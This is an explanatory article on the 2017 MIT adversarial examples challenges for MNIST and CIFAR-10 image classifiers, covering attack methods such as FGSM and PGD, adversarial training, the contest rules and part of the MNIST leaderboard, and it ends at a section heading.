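# The MNIST and CIFAR-10 adversarial examples challenges of 2017

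## Adversarial examples and how a defense is tested

Aleksander Mądry's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) started the MNIST and CIFAR-10 adversarial examples challenges, two open contests in attacking image classifiers, in June and July 2017. The group had trained two neural networks to classify images correctly despite small, deliberately chosen changes, and it asked other researchers to make those networks fail. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) contains both the training method and the invitation. The group had already attacked the networks itself and expected outsiders' attacks to give a more accurate measurement of their robustness.

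Each challenge is named after a public image dataset. MNIST contains 70,000 grey-scale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels, of which 10,000 are reserved for testing. The task is to identify the digit, and ordinary networks get more than 99% of the test images right. CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes, including airplane, cat and truck. It also reserves 10,000 images for testing, but they are harder to classify, and a good network in 2017 got about 95% right.

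### Small changes and their limit

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a classifier get it wrong. Christian Szegedy and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), after finding that changes too small for a person to notice could alter a trained network's answer.

A test needs a number for "slightly". The challenges set a perturbation limit, written ε (epsilon), which is the most that any one pixel may change. It is 0.3 for MNIST, on a scale where 0 is black and 1 is white, and 8 for CIFAR-10, on the usual scale from 0 to 255. If x is the original image and x′ the altered one, the rule is

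|x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i.

The ℓ∞ ("ell-infinity") distance between two images is the largest difference at any single pixel. The ℓ∞ ball around an image x is the set of all images within distance ε of x. This ball is shaped like a box, because every pixel can change by up to ε in either direction, regardless of how much the others change. An attack restricted to this ball is called an ℓ∞ attack.

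On MNIST, an attack may change each pixel by up to 0.3, as long as the pixel stays between 0 (background) and 1 (full ink). A background pixel may therefore rise to 0.3, and a mid-grey pixel at 0.5 may end anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8. On CIFAR-10, each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value from 0 to 255, and an attack may change each value by up to 8, or 8/255 ≈ 0.031 of the full range. A red value of 100 may become anything from 92 to 108, which is hard to notice.

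The MNIST limit is thus almost ten times the CIFAR-10 limit. MNIST pixels are nearly all ink or no ink, so a person can still read the digit after a change of 0.3. Photographs tolerate much less. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a set of testing guidelines that Mądry co-wrote, notes that noise of 0.2 already makes most CIFAR-10 images unrecognizable. At a limit of 0.5 or more, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can do better than guess.

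The box is a convention and a poor model of what a real attacker might do. Rotating a digit by a few degrees produces an image outside the box, although the digit stays the same. Carlini and colleagues call limits of this kind highly restrictive but defend them as a research tool. Because the rule is exact, a claim of robustness can be shown to be false, and a classifier that fails inside the box will almost certainly fail under looser, more realistic rules too.

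### Why small changes add up

A linear classifier shows how a change of a few percent per pixel can overturn an answer. Suppose it multiplies each pixel xᵢ by a weight wᵢ, adds up the products, and answers "7" if the total score is positive and "3" if it is negative. An attacker who changes pixel i by ηᵢ changes the score by the sum of all the products wᵢηᵢ. No single product can be larger than ε|wᵢ|. The attacker reaches that maximum on every pixel at once by moving each one the full ε in the direction that its weight's sign dictates. The largest possible shift of the score is therefore

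ε · (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|).

Suppose four pixels have values 0.6, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.5, and weights 1, −2, 2 and −1. The score is 0.6 − 0.8 + 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.3, so the answer is "7". The absolute weights add up to 6, so with ε = 0.1 the attacker can move the score by 0.6, twice what is needed to bring it to zero. Lowering the pixels with positive weights by 0.1 and raising the others by 0.1 gives 0.5, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6. The score is then 0.5 − 1.0 + 0.8 − 0.6 = −0.3, and the answer changes to "3".

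A real image has many more pixels, and the shift grows with their number while ε stays the same. With the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, weights of size 0.1 and ε = 0.3, the score can move by 23.5. Random noise of the same strength typically shifts the score by only about 0.84, because the contributions of individual pixels mostly cancel. This is smaller by a factor of 28, the square root of 784. A classifier can therefore handle a noisy image well and still fail on a deliberately chosen change that looks no worse.

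Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave this argument in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* and tested it on a linear classifier that separates threes from sevens in MNIST. The classifier's error rate rose from 1.6% on the original images to 99% at ε = 0.25. They also argued that deep networks fail for the same reason, since their designers build them from nearly linear parts to make training easy. Measurements in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) cast doubt on this claim, because the path from an image to its adversarial version crossed many linear pieces of the network, more than a path in a random direction did. The sum above is exact for a linear classifier but only a rough guide for a deep network.

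### Attacks that follow the gradient

Rough or not, the guide yields a fast attack. Goodfellow and colleagues called it the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y)).

Here x is the original image, y its correct label and θ the network's weights. L is the loss, which grows as the network assigns less probability to the correct label. It is usually the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of that probability. The gradient ∇ₓ L lists how fast the loss rises as each pixel's value increases. The sign function keeps only the direction, +1 or −1, so every pixel moves by the full ε. The attacker then clips any value outside the valid pixel range. At ε = 0.25, this single step made a maxout network, a strong MNIST model of the time, misclassify 89.4% of the altered test images.

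FGSM measures the slope once, at the original image, and trusts it all the way to the edge of the box. If the loss curves on the way, the step may end somewhere harmless. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and measures the slope afresh at each one:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)) ).

The superscript t counts the steps, and α is the step size, well below ε. Π is the projection, which returns the image to the allowed box after each step. For an ℓ∞ box this is simple clipping. An MNIST pixel that began at 0.10 may go no higher than 0.40, so if a step carries it to 0.405, the projection sets it back to 0.40. In their own tests Mądry and colleagues took 40 or 100 steps of 0.01 on MNIST and 7 or 20 steps of 2, on the 0 to 255 scale, on CIFAR-10. (The name speaks of descent although the attacker climbs; descending on the negative of the loss is the same thing.)

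PGD can stop at a local maximum of the loss that is not the highest point in the box. Where it stops depends on where it starts, so attackers run it several times, each time from a different random point in the box. These repeated runs are called random restarts, and an image counts as robust only if every run fails. Suppose one run breaks images 1 to 5 out of a hundred and another breaks images 4 to 8. Each run alone leaves an accuracy of 95%, but together they break eight images, so the accuracy to report is 92%.

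Restarts added little when Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The loss peaks it reached lay far apart in the box but had nearly the same height, with no extreme outliers. They therefore conjectured that no attack that relies on gradients would do much better than PGD. As they acknowledged, the evidence does not exclude a rare, isolated peak that gradient steps seldom reach. It also covers only the networks they examined.

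Attackers can also change what they climb. Cross-entropy works on probabilities, and these flatten out when a network is very confident. A classifier's last layer produces one raw score per class, and a formula called softmax converts the scores to probabilities. If the correct class leads its only rival by 10, its probability is about 0.99995, and the slope of the loss with respect to that lead is about 0.00005. At a lead of 200 ordinary computer arithmetic rounds the slope to zero, and an attack that follows slopes has nothing to follow. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, therefore worked with the raw scores. For an attacker who is content with any wrong answer, their loss amounts to

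(highest score among the wrong classes) − (score of the correct class).

This is the CW loss. It is positive once the attack has succeeded, and its slope does not shrink as the network grows more confident. Carlini and Wagner compared seven objectives. The worst was cross-entropy, which earlier papers had recommended most often, and the best found adversarial examples with changes about a third as large. Carlini and Wagner paired their loss with a search for the smallest change that works. Mądry and colleagues adopted the loss but not the search, and used PGD to maximize it inside the fixed box.

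### What the attacker knows

All of these formulas require the network's weights, because the gradient depends on them. An attack that uses the weights is called a white-box attack, and one that doesn't is called a black-box attack. There are two main ways to make a black-box attack.

A transfer attack builds adversarial examples on another model and tries them on the target. It works because networks trained for the same task tend to make the same mistakes. Szegedy and colleagues noticed this in 2013, even between networks trained on different sets of images. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) showed that the attacker does not need the original training data. They sent images to a digit classifier hosted by Amazon, used the returned labels to train a simple substitute model, and ran FGSM on the substitute with ε = 0.3. After 800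 requests, the Amazon classifier misclassified 96.19% of the resulting images.

A query attack repeatedly queries the target, without using a substitute model, and uses the outputs to guide changes to the image. If the target returns scores, the attacker can change one pixel slightly and estimate the gradient at that pixel from the change in score. Estimating the full gradient for an MNIST image this way takes at least 784 queries, which is why such attacks are slow. If the target returns only a label, the attacker can still start from a misclassified image and move towards the original along the boundary between the two labels. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019) call these score-based and decision-based attacks in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, and *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) still uses the same categories.

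A white-box test is stricter than a black-box test because an attacker who has the weights can do everything an outsider can, and more. Carlini and colleagues recommend white-box testing as the default, citing the principle from cryptography that a system should stay secure even if everything about it is public except a small, replaceable key. A network's weights are a poor key because replacing them means retraining the network.

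### Bounds, and gradients that mislead

A classifier's true robust accuracy is the share of test images for which it gives the right answer at every point in the box around the image. Nobody can check every point, since the corners of an MNIST box alone number 2⁷⁸⁴, or about 10²³⁶. Testers instead run an attack and count the images that the classifier still gets right. An adversarial example proves that an image is not robust, but an attack that finds none may have missed one. The measured accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true one, and a better attack can only lower it.

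For some networks, a verification program can prove that no point in the box around a given image changes the answer. The share of images with such a proof is a lower bound on robust accuracy, because the remaining images may also be robust. Suppose that attacks break 1,000 of 10,000 test images and a program proves 6,000 others safe. The true robust accuracy then lies between 60% and 90%, with 3,000 images undecided. For the four-pixel classifier above, the two bounds meet. Its score of 0.3 can shift by at most 6ε, so the answer is provably safe for any ε below 0.05, and above 0.05 the attack always succeeds. There is no such formula for deep networks. In 2019 Carlini and colleagues still described exact verification as often out of reach for networks of even modest size. A proof also covers only the images that someone has checked.

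An upper bound is of little use if it comes from a weak attack, and some networks weaken attacks without being any more robust. Papernot and colleagues called this gradient masking: the model has no useful gradients for an attacker to follow, although adversarial examples exist. Suppose the four-pixel classifier hid its score and output only 1 for "7" and 0 for "3". Its output would be flat almost everywhere, so the gradient would be zero and FGSM would not change any pixels. A tester who knew only FGSM would report perfect robustness. Yet the classifier would still label the altered image 0.5, 0.5, 0.4, 0.6 as "3", and an attacker could compute that image on a copy with a visible score and then use it against the original.

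Masking can also arise unintentionally during training. Florian Tramèr and colleagues reported in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) that networks trained on one-step attacks can learn to distort the gradient near each image. The one-step attack then changes the image in the wrong direction, so the network looks robust to it while other attacks still succeed. An earlier experiment by Papernot and colleagues shows the same pattern. They trained an MNIST network on FGSM examples with a limit of 0.15 and attacked it with a limit of 0.3. FGSM examples computed on the network itself succeeded on 10.12% of images, but those computed on a substitute network succeeded on 38.54%. The attack that used less information about the network succeeded almost four times as often, which makes sense only if the network's own gradients were misleading.

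Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, later collected such anomalies into a list of warning signs:

- A one-step attack does better than one with many steps.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box attack.
- An attack with no perturbation limit fails on some images.
- Random sampling of 100,000 or more points in the box turns up adversarial examples that gradient attacks have missed.
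- A much larger limit does not make the attack more successful.

These checks can reveal a bad test, but they cannot certify a good one, because a network that passes them all may still fail against an attack that nobody has tried. Athalye and colleagues point out that an attacker needs only one method that works, while a defender has to show that none does.

### Defenses in early 2017

Before the challenges, the people who proposed a defense were usually the ones who tested it. They chose the attacks, set the number of steps and reported the result, and few others had reason to repeat the work. Even in 2019, Carlini and colleagues counted about one paper that re-examined existing defenses for every ten that proposed new ones.

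Carlini and Wagner wrote in 2016 that many early attempts to secure neural networks had failed or had helped only marginally, and they found that defensive distillation, then among the most promising methods, failed too. Some published accuracy figures could not have been true. Mądry and colleagues point to a 2015 paper by Uri Shaham and colleagues that reported 70% accuracy at a perturbation limit of 0.7, a limit at which an attacker can make every image the same grey. Shaham's group had tested the network only with FGSM.

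## How the challenge models were trained

Shaham's group had also trained its network against the same kind of one-step attack it used for testing. Mądry and colleagues instead defined what a robust network should achieve and derived both the training method and the test from that definition.

### The min-max objective

Ordinary training is a search for weights θ that make the average loss small:

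min over θ of E[ L(θ, x, y) ].

E stands for the average over images x and their labels y. This average covers only the images themselves and none of the other points in the boxes around them, so a network can have a tiny loss and still fail a short distance away. Mądry and colleagues replaced the loss at each image with the highest loss anywhere in its box:

min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ], with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i.

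Here δ is the perturbation, the difference between the altered image and the original. In the inner maximization, an attacker looks for the allowed perturbation that gives this network the highest loss. The defender then chooses weights that keep even this worst-case loss low, which is the outer minimization. Problems of this form belong to robust optimization, a field that goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald in 1939.

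A low value of this objective implies correct answers. A network that misclassifies an image assigns the correct label a probability of at most one half, so its cross-entropy loss is at least ln 2, or about 0.69. If the highest loss in the box is below 0.69, the box contains no adversarial example, and no attack restricted to the box can succeed. This is why the group described its objective as a guarantee against a whole class of attacks.

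The converse does not hold, because a model can classify an image correctly and still have a high loss. Volkan Cevher gives an example with four classes in his EPFL lecture course, *Mathematics of Data* (2023). After one perturbation of a dog picture, the model gives probabilities of 0.49 for dog and 0.51 for cat, so it misclassifies the picture with a loss of 0.71. After another, it gives 0.26 for dog and 0.24, 0.25 and 0.25 for the other classes, so it still answers "dog", but with a loss of 1.35. An attacker who maximizes cross-entropy would therefore choose the second perturbation, even though it does not cause an error. In *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2024) attribute part of the method's limited success to this mismatch between loss and error.

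Two groups, including Shaham's, had already worked with versions of the min-max formula in 2015. They considered the inner maximum hard to compute, so they approximated it with a single gradient step. Mądry and colleagues used PGD instead and examined how close it came to the maximum.

### The training loop

The networks learned by stochastic gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks, with an attack inserted before each update. Cevher breaks the loop down roughly as follows:

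1. Set the weights to random starting values.
2. Draw a small random batch of training images.
3. Hold the weights fixed and attack each image in the batch. In the MIT version, PGD starts from a random point in the image's box.
4. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights at the attacked images, and average it over the batch.
5. Move the weights a small step against that gradient, and return to step 2.

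Each training step uses the gradient with respect to the pixels to attack the images, then the gradient with respect to the weights to update the network. The attacked images replace the originals, so the network trains on a clean image only by chance. The group saw no benefit in restarting PGD several times within a batch, since every image gets a new random start on each pass through the data.

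The four-pixel classifier with weights 1, −2, 2 and −1 can illustrate one pass through the training loop. Its image has pixels 0.6, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.5 and the label "7". For two classes, the cross-entropy at score s is ln(1 + e⁻ˢ), so the original score of 0.3 gives a loss of 0.55. With ε = 0.1, the attack changes the pixels to 0.5, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6, which lowers the score to −0.3 and raises the loss to 0.85. With a step size of 1, the update adds 0.574 times each attacked pixel to the corresponding weight, giving new weights of about 1.29, −1.71, 2.23 and −0.66. The original image now scores 0.87, and an attacker can lower that by at most 0.59, so the classifier answers "7" for every image the attacker can produce from it.

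An ordinary update on the clean image would also have protected this image from the attack, but by a smaller margin. The sum of the absolute weights limits how much an attacker can change the model's output on any image. The ordinary update would have raised this sum from 6 to 6.09, while the adversarial update lowered it to 5.89.

### The two recipes

The MNIST network is small, with two convolutional layers that slide small grids of weights, called filters, across the image. The first layer has 32 filters and the second has 64. Each is followed by a max-pooling layer, which keeps only the largest value in every 2 by 2 block. After the second max-pooling layer comes a fully connected layer of 1,024 units. The training attack took 40 PGD steps of size 0.01 within the limit of 0.3.

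For CIFAR-10 the group used a residual network, a deep design in which shortcuts carry each block's input past the block and add it to the output. Its layers were ten times wider than in the original design, and it had five residual units with up to 640 filters each. The group also cropped and flipped the training photographs at random to add variety. The training attack took 7 steps of 2 within the limit of 8, enough to move a colour value from its original level to the limit and partly back. According to *pytorch adversarial training*, an independent reimplementation based on the group's code, the learning rate (the size of the weight updates) was 0.1 for the first 40,000 updates, 0.01 up to 60,000 and 0.001 after that.

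The attack accounts for most of the computation in training. Each PGD step requires its own gradient, so each weight update takes about 8 gradient computations on CIFAR-10 and about 41 on MNIST, compared with one in ordinary training.

### Why train on the attacked image?

Step 4 of the loop assumes that the gradient at the perturbation found by the attack points in the right direction. This is not obvious, because the attack finds the worst perturbation for the current weights, and a different one may be the worst once the weights change.

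The group's justification is a theorem that John Danskin published in the 1960s. Write φ(θ) for the highest loss in the box around one image. If exactly one perturbation δ* reaches that height, then

∇φ(θ) = ∇θ L(θ, x + δ*, y).

The gradient of the worst-case loss is thus the ordinary gradient at the worst-case image, which step 4 computes. Roughly speaking, a tiny change in the weights may slightly move the loss's peak, δ*, but the loss hardly depends on the exact position near the peak, so one can treat δ* as fixed.

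The theorem requires a loss that varies smoothly with the weights. These networks do not meet that condition because their ReLU units have a kink at zero, where the output stops being flat and starts to rise, and max-pooling has kinks too. Mądry and colleagues considered this harmless because training almost never lands exactly on a kink.

The theorem also requires the true maximum, but PGD finds only local maxima. The group argued that a local maximum is the highest point of some smaller region around it, so the update still makes progress against an attacker confined to that region. This is reasonable as long as the local maximum is high. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) notes that the weight update can be misleading if the attack stops far below the true maximum. In practice, people often stop the attack early to save time. *Adversarial Robustness Against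 the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) concedes that the theorem does not strictly apply for this reason, but recommends the method because it works.

The serious problem turned out to be that the worst-case perturbation may not be unique. According to a corollary in the 2017 paper, the gradient at *any* worst-case perturbation gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss φ, even when several perturbations tie. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues disproved this with a counterexample in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (2023). Cevher, a co-author, uses a very simple counterexample in his lectures. The network has a single weight θ, the perturbation δ ranges from −1 to 1, and the loss is θδ, so the worst-case loss is |θ|. At θ = 0 all perturbations tie, and someone who picks δ = 1 gets a gradient of 1 and moves θ below zero, which raises the worst-case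 loss however short the step.

In that example θ = 0 was already the best possible value, but with a second weight b, the gradient step can raise the worst-case loss even when another step would lower it. If the loss is 3θδ + b, the worst case is 3|θ| + b. Starting from θ = 0 and using δ = 1 again, a step of size t takes θ to −3t and b to b − t, which raises the worst-case loss by 8t. Lowering b alone would have reduced it. The corollary's proof shows that the worst-case loss rises along the gradient and infers that it must fall in the opposite direction, but at a kink it can rise in both directions. For images, this means that a weight update that protects against one adversarial example may expose the network to another, as *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) explains.

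The method still worked. In the group's plots, the loss on attacked training images fell over roughly 100,000 updates on MNIST and 75,000 on CIFAR-10. Latorre and colleagues devised an alternative that takes several worst-case perturbations into account, and on CIFAR-10 it gained robustness faster early in training. They also report that plain PGD training does better on networks with ReLU units and batch normalization (a standard rescaling of the values between layers), and that current theory cannot explain why.

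The evidence that adversarial training made the challenge models robust comes from measurements, because proofs exist only for much simpler settings. In *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks*, Mianjy and Arora prove that adversarial training succeeds for two-layer networks, but they change the loss that the attacker maximizes and assume that a linear classifier can separate the classes. In *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) show that if the attacker and defender take turns playing their best response, the process may never converge, even for a linear classifier.

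### How close PGD comes to the worst case

The most important of these measurements concerns the inner maximum, because a low training loss means little if the attack used in training misses the worst perturbations. The group tested this with 100,000 random starts per image on five test images from each dataset, for both standard and adversarially trained networks.

Attacks on the same image ended with similar losses within each kind of network, but the losses were much higher on standard networks than on adversarially trained ones. In plots of the loss during individual attacks, the loss axis goes up to 150 for a standard MNIST network and 5 for an adversarially trained one. For CIFAR-10, the corresponding limits are 80 and 0.3.

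The peaks were about as far apart as random points in the box, and the perturbations were nearly at right angles to each other. Along a straight line between two peaks, the loss was lower in the middle but still well above the loss at a random point. Some successful perturbations pointed away from the gradient at the original image, so FGSM could not have found them.

If, as the group conjectured, no gradient-based attack would do much better than PGD, a network that withstands PGD should withstand every first-order attack, meaning any that relies on gradients of the loss with respect to the input. Mądry and colleagues compared this to cryptography, where a system counts as secure if it withstands every attacker with a realistic amount of computing power. They expected black-box attackers, who have less information, to do even worse.

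A narrow cluster cannot establish that much, because even 100,000 starts could miss an isolated peak in a box with 784 dimensions, let alone the 3,072 of a CIFAR-10 image. The experiment also cannot detect gradient masking. If a network's gradients were zero everywhere, PGD would never leave its starting points, and the final losses could form a low, narrow cluster just as they would on a robust network. The conjecture also does not cover attacks that use no gradients. The group's 2019 revision of the paper reports that such an attack beat PGD on the MNIST network under a different measure of distance.

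Even when loss peaks have similar heights, a slightly higher one can be enough to make the network misclassify an image that is close to the threshold between a right and a wrong answer. On the paper's MNIST network, one run of 100-step PGD left an accuracy of 91.8%, and 20 restarts lowered it to 89.3%. The extra runs caused errors on about 250 images that the network had classified correctly after the first run.

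The many local maxima with similar loss also weaken the argument from Danskin's theorem. When distant perturbations produce nearly equal losses, the gradient at just one of them is a poor guide to the worst-case loss.

### Larger networks

Robust classification can require a more complicated boundary than ordinary classification. A straight line may separate the points of two classes but still cut through the boxes around some of them. The boundary then has to bend to keep every box on the correct side, and a network needs more capacity, meaning more filters and units, to represent it.

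The group tested the effect of network size on MNIST, starting with two convolutional layers of 2 and 4 filters and a fully connected layer of 64 units. It then doubled the network's size repeatedly, up to 16 times the original. Even small versions learned to classify digits under ordinary training, but under PGD training they gave the same answer for every image. Larger versions could fit the attacked images, and the adversarial loss fell as the size increased.

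On CIFAR-10, the group compared the original residual network with the version ten times as wide and trained each in three ways. Accuracies are for the full test set, and the PGD attack uses 20 steps.

| Training | Network | No attack | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | original | 92.7% | 27.5% | 0.8% |
| Standard | wide | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| On FGSM examples | original | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% |
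| On FGSM examples | wide | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| On PGD examples | original | 79.4% | 51.7% | 43.7% |
| On PGD examples | wide | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

With PGD training, the extra width raised accuracy by 7.9 points on unaltered images but only 2.1 points under the PGD attack. It had a far greater effect on the training images, where the average loss under attack fell from 1.11 to 0.0218. Each misclassified image has a loss of at least 0.69, so the wide network misclassified at most about 3% of the attacked training images. Under the same 7-step attack, it misclassified half of the test images. The network had nearly solved the min-max problem for its training images, but much of that robustness did not carry over to new ones, and more width alone could not have closed this gap.

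Longer adversarial training can reduce a network's accuracy under attack, a decline called robust overfitting. In results from Cevher's lecture, a CIFAR-10 network trained with 10-step PGD had 46.74% accuracy under that attack at its best point in training and 39.90% at the end.

### Why one-step examples were not enough

In the table, the wide network trained on FGSM examples correctly classified 95.1% of FGSM-altered test images but none of the PGD-altered ones. It correctly classified only 90.3% of the unaltered images. An attack should make images harder to classify, so the FGSM perturbation must have been helping the network.

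Mądry and colleagues attribute this to label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its change, and it can produce only one adversarial example per image for a given network. Because this set of perturbations is so narrow, the network can learn to recognize the change and read the label from it, without becoming robust in the rest of the box. Adding a small random step before FGSM made almost no difference in the test, with 95.0% still correct.

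The same thing happened on MNIST, where a network trained on FGSM examples scored 92.9% on clean digits, 99.9% on FGSM examples and 0.0% against PGD. One-step training is less risky at small perturbation limits, because the loss is close to linear across the range of allowed perturbations and FGSM finds points near those PGD would find.

The collapse can come late in training. In Cevher's table, an FGSM-trained CIFAR-10 network's accuracy under 10-step PGD was 42.64% at its best point, almost as high as that of a PGD-trained network, but 1.49% at the end. Its accuracy under FGSM stayed at 94% throughout, so a defender who tested only with FGSM would have missed the collapse.

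### The paper's results

The group attacked its trained networks in several ways. For the transfer attacks in the last row, it used PGD to generate adversarial examples against a separately trained copy of the same network.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD as in training (40 or 7 steps) | 93.2% | 50.0% |
| PGD with more steps (100 or 20) | 91.8% | 45.8% |
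| PGD, 100 steps, 20 restarts | 89.3% | not reported |
| PGD on the CW loss (40 or 30 steps) | 94.0% | 46.8% |
| Transfer from a copy | 95.7% | 64.2% |

A standard MNIST network of the same design correctly classified 99.2% of unaltered digits but only 6.4% of those altered by FGSM. Adversarial training made the network more robust but lowered its accuracy on unaltered digits by 0.4 points. On CIFAR-10 it lowered ordinary accuracy by 7.9 points, and the network still misclassified more than half of the images under attack. The CIFAR-10 network was also tested less thoroughly than the MNIST network, since the group listed no run with restarts. It explained that other settings had not lowered the accuracy significantly.

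These numbers are for the networks in the paper, but outsiders attacked secret models, which the group trained separately with the same code and different random starting weights. The project pages, MadryLab's *MNIST challenge* (2017) and *CIFAR10 challenge* (2017), list the group's own white-box measurements of the secret models. The MNIST model had 92.52% accuracy under one run of 100-step PGD and 89.62% with 50 restarts, and the CIFAR-10 model had 47.04% under 20-step PGD. These results are within about one point of the paper's, which suggests that the recipe gives similar results each time. But one point on MNIST is 100 test images, and later contest entries differed by a few hundredths of a point, so the secret models' figures are the right baseline for the leaderboards.

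Mądry and colleagues concluded in June 2017 that "secure neural networks are within reach". The claim covered both MNIST and CIFAR-10, although they called the CIFAR-10 result "still far from satisfactory" in the same paper. At that point, they had tested their models only with their own attacks.

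## The contest rules and the transfer attacks on the secret models

To get attacks from outsiders, the group released the training code, the network architecture and two trained networks for each dataset: the public model, trained on PGD examples, and the standard model, trained on ordinary images. Entrants had to attack a third network, the secret model. On MNIST, according to Mądry and colleagues, the secret and public models differed only in their random starting weights. The group withheld the secret model's weights and its random seed, the number that determines all of a program's random choices. With the seed, anyone could have rerun the training on the public images and obtained much the same weights.

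Entrants knew the architecture and training procedure of the secret models but could not query them, so they were limited to transfer attacks. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr and colleagues formally define this kind of attacker and call it non-interactive.

### How an entry worked

Each entry was an altered copy of the full test set, which contained 10,000 digits for MNIST or 10,000 photographs for CIFAR-10. Entrants emailed the file to the organizers, who ran a script to check that every pixel stayed within the perturbation limit and the valid range, and then to count the secret model's correct answers. The organizers replied with the model's accuracy and its prediction for every image. An attack that pushed the accuracy below all earlier entries went to the top of the leaderboard. The organizers could also list a weaker attack if its method was new, and they encouraged entrants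 to disclose how their attacks worked.

Because a file held only one version of each image, entrants lost the benefit of random restarts. If two runs each broke five images, and together broke eight different ones, an entrant would still have scored only about five, since they had to choose between the two versions of each image without knowing which one worked.

An entrant could have gotten around this by merging the successes of two scored files into a third, since the published rules did not limit the number of submissions. But Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly (2019), in *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks*, state that the submitted attacks relied on transfer and did not query the model.

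### Committing to a hidden model

The group published a SHA-256 digest of each secret model file so that entrants could later check that the organizers had not swapped in a tougher model after seeing the attacks. SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number, usually written as 64 hexadecimal digits. The MNIST digest begins with 14eea09c. Changing one bit of the file produces a different digest, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same one. The digest also can't be used to recover the weights. Once the group released the file, anyone could compute its digest, compare it with the published one, and rerun an old entry to check the score.

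The digest did not show how the group had picked that file, so an organizer could train twenty networks and commit to the one that resisted attacks best. Entrants could partly check for this by training their own copies with the same code and seeing whether these behaved similarly. The group's own measurements on the secret models were also within about a percentage point of those in its paper.

### Dates

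The organizers planned to keep each model secret for about two months and then extended both contests.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Organizers' first entries | 28 June 2017 | 12 July 2017 |
| Extended deadline | 15 October 2017 | 15 October 2017 |
| Release of the secret weights | 19 October 2017 | 10 December 2017 |
| Start of the white-box leaderboard | 6 November 2017 | 10 December 2017 |

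The organizers announced the MNIST extension on 14 September, citing increased interest. They also moved the original CIFAR-10 deadline of 15 September after requests from entrants. They closed the black-box contest for CIFAR-10 on 10 December, so attackers had five months to work on that model, compared with less than four on the MNIST one. White-box submissions for MNIST remained open until 3 May 2022.

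### The MNIST leaderboard

The organizers seeded the leaderboard with four standard attacks as reference points. Attacks were ranked by the secret model's accuracy, so a lower number means a stronger attack. The best final result came from AdvGAN, which Xiao, Li and colleagues describe in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks* (2018).

| Attack | Entrant | Date in 2017 | Accuracy |
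|---|---|---|---|
| AdvGAN | AdvGAN team | 25 September | 92.76% |
| PGD on three adversarially trained copies | Florian Tramèr | 5 July | 93.54% |
| FGSM with CW loss on "model B" | Florian Tramèr | 29 June | 94.36% |
| FGSM with CW loss on the standard model | seeded | 28 June | 96.08% |
| PGD with cross-entropy on the standard model | seeded | 28 June | 96.81% |
| Gaussian filter on selected pixels, using the public model | anonymous | 27 August | 97.33% |
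| FGSM with cross-entropy on the public model | seeded | 28 June | 97.66% |
| PGD with cross-entropy on the public model | seeded | 28 June | 97.79% |

In three months, outsiders lowered the model's accuracy 3.32 points further than the best seeded entry had, raising the number of misclassified digits from 392 to 724 out of 10,000. The model would have misclassified some of these even without an attack. The network in the paper got 98.8% of unaltered digits right, which suggests about 120 such errors.

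The public model closely resembled the target, yet it was the worst source of adversarial examples among the seeded entries. Even a one-step attack on the standard model did better. Tramèr and colleagues saw a similar pattern on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, where FGSM examples transferred more often than those from multi-step attacks. This is probably because each further step fits the perturbation more closely to the peculiarities of one network. The choice of copy may matter too. In the challenge organizers' paper, 40-step PGD on an independently trained copy left the target with 96.0% accuracy, compared with 97.79% for the seeded entry that used the public model.

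Tramèr submitted his first entry a day after the contest opened. He ran FGSM on model B from *Ensemble Adversarial Training* instead of a network with the challenge architecture. Model B has three convolutional layers instead of two, larger filters and no pooling. It also uses dropout, which ignores a random fifth of the pixels in each image during training. Tramèr and colleagues had found that black-box attacks on adversarially trained networks were stronger when the source network had a different architecture.

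For his second entry, Tramèr used the published recipe to train three networks of his own and ran PGD against all of them. The usual way to attack several networks together is to add up their losses and follow the gradient of the sum. Suppose raising a certain pixel changes the three losses at rates of 3, 2 and −1. An attack on the third network alone would lower the pixel, but the sum is 4, so the joint attack raises it. The joint attack therefore tends to favor changes that work on several networks over changes that work on only one, and these are more likely to work on a fourth. The entry reduced accuracy to 93.54%, 4.25 points lower than PGD on the public model alone did. But combining networks doesn't always help. On ImageNet, Tramèr and colleagues did no better attacking three source networks together than attacking them one at a time.

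### How AdvGAN works

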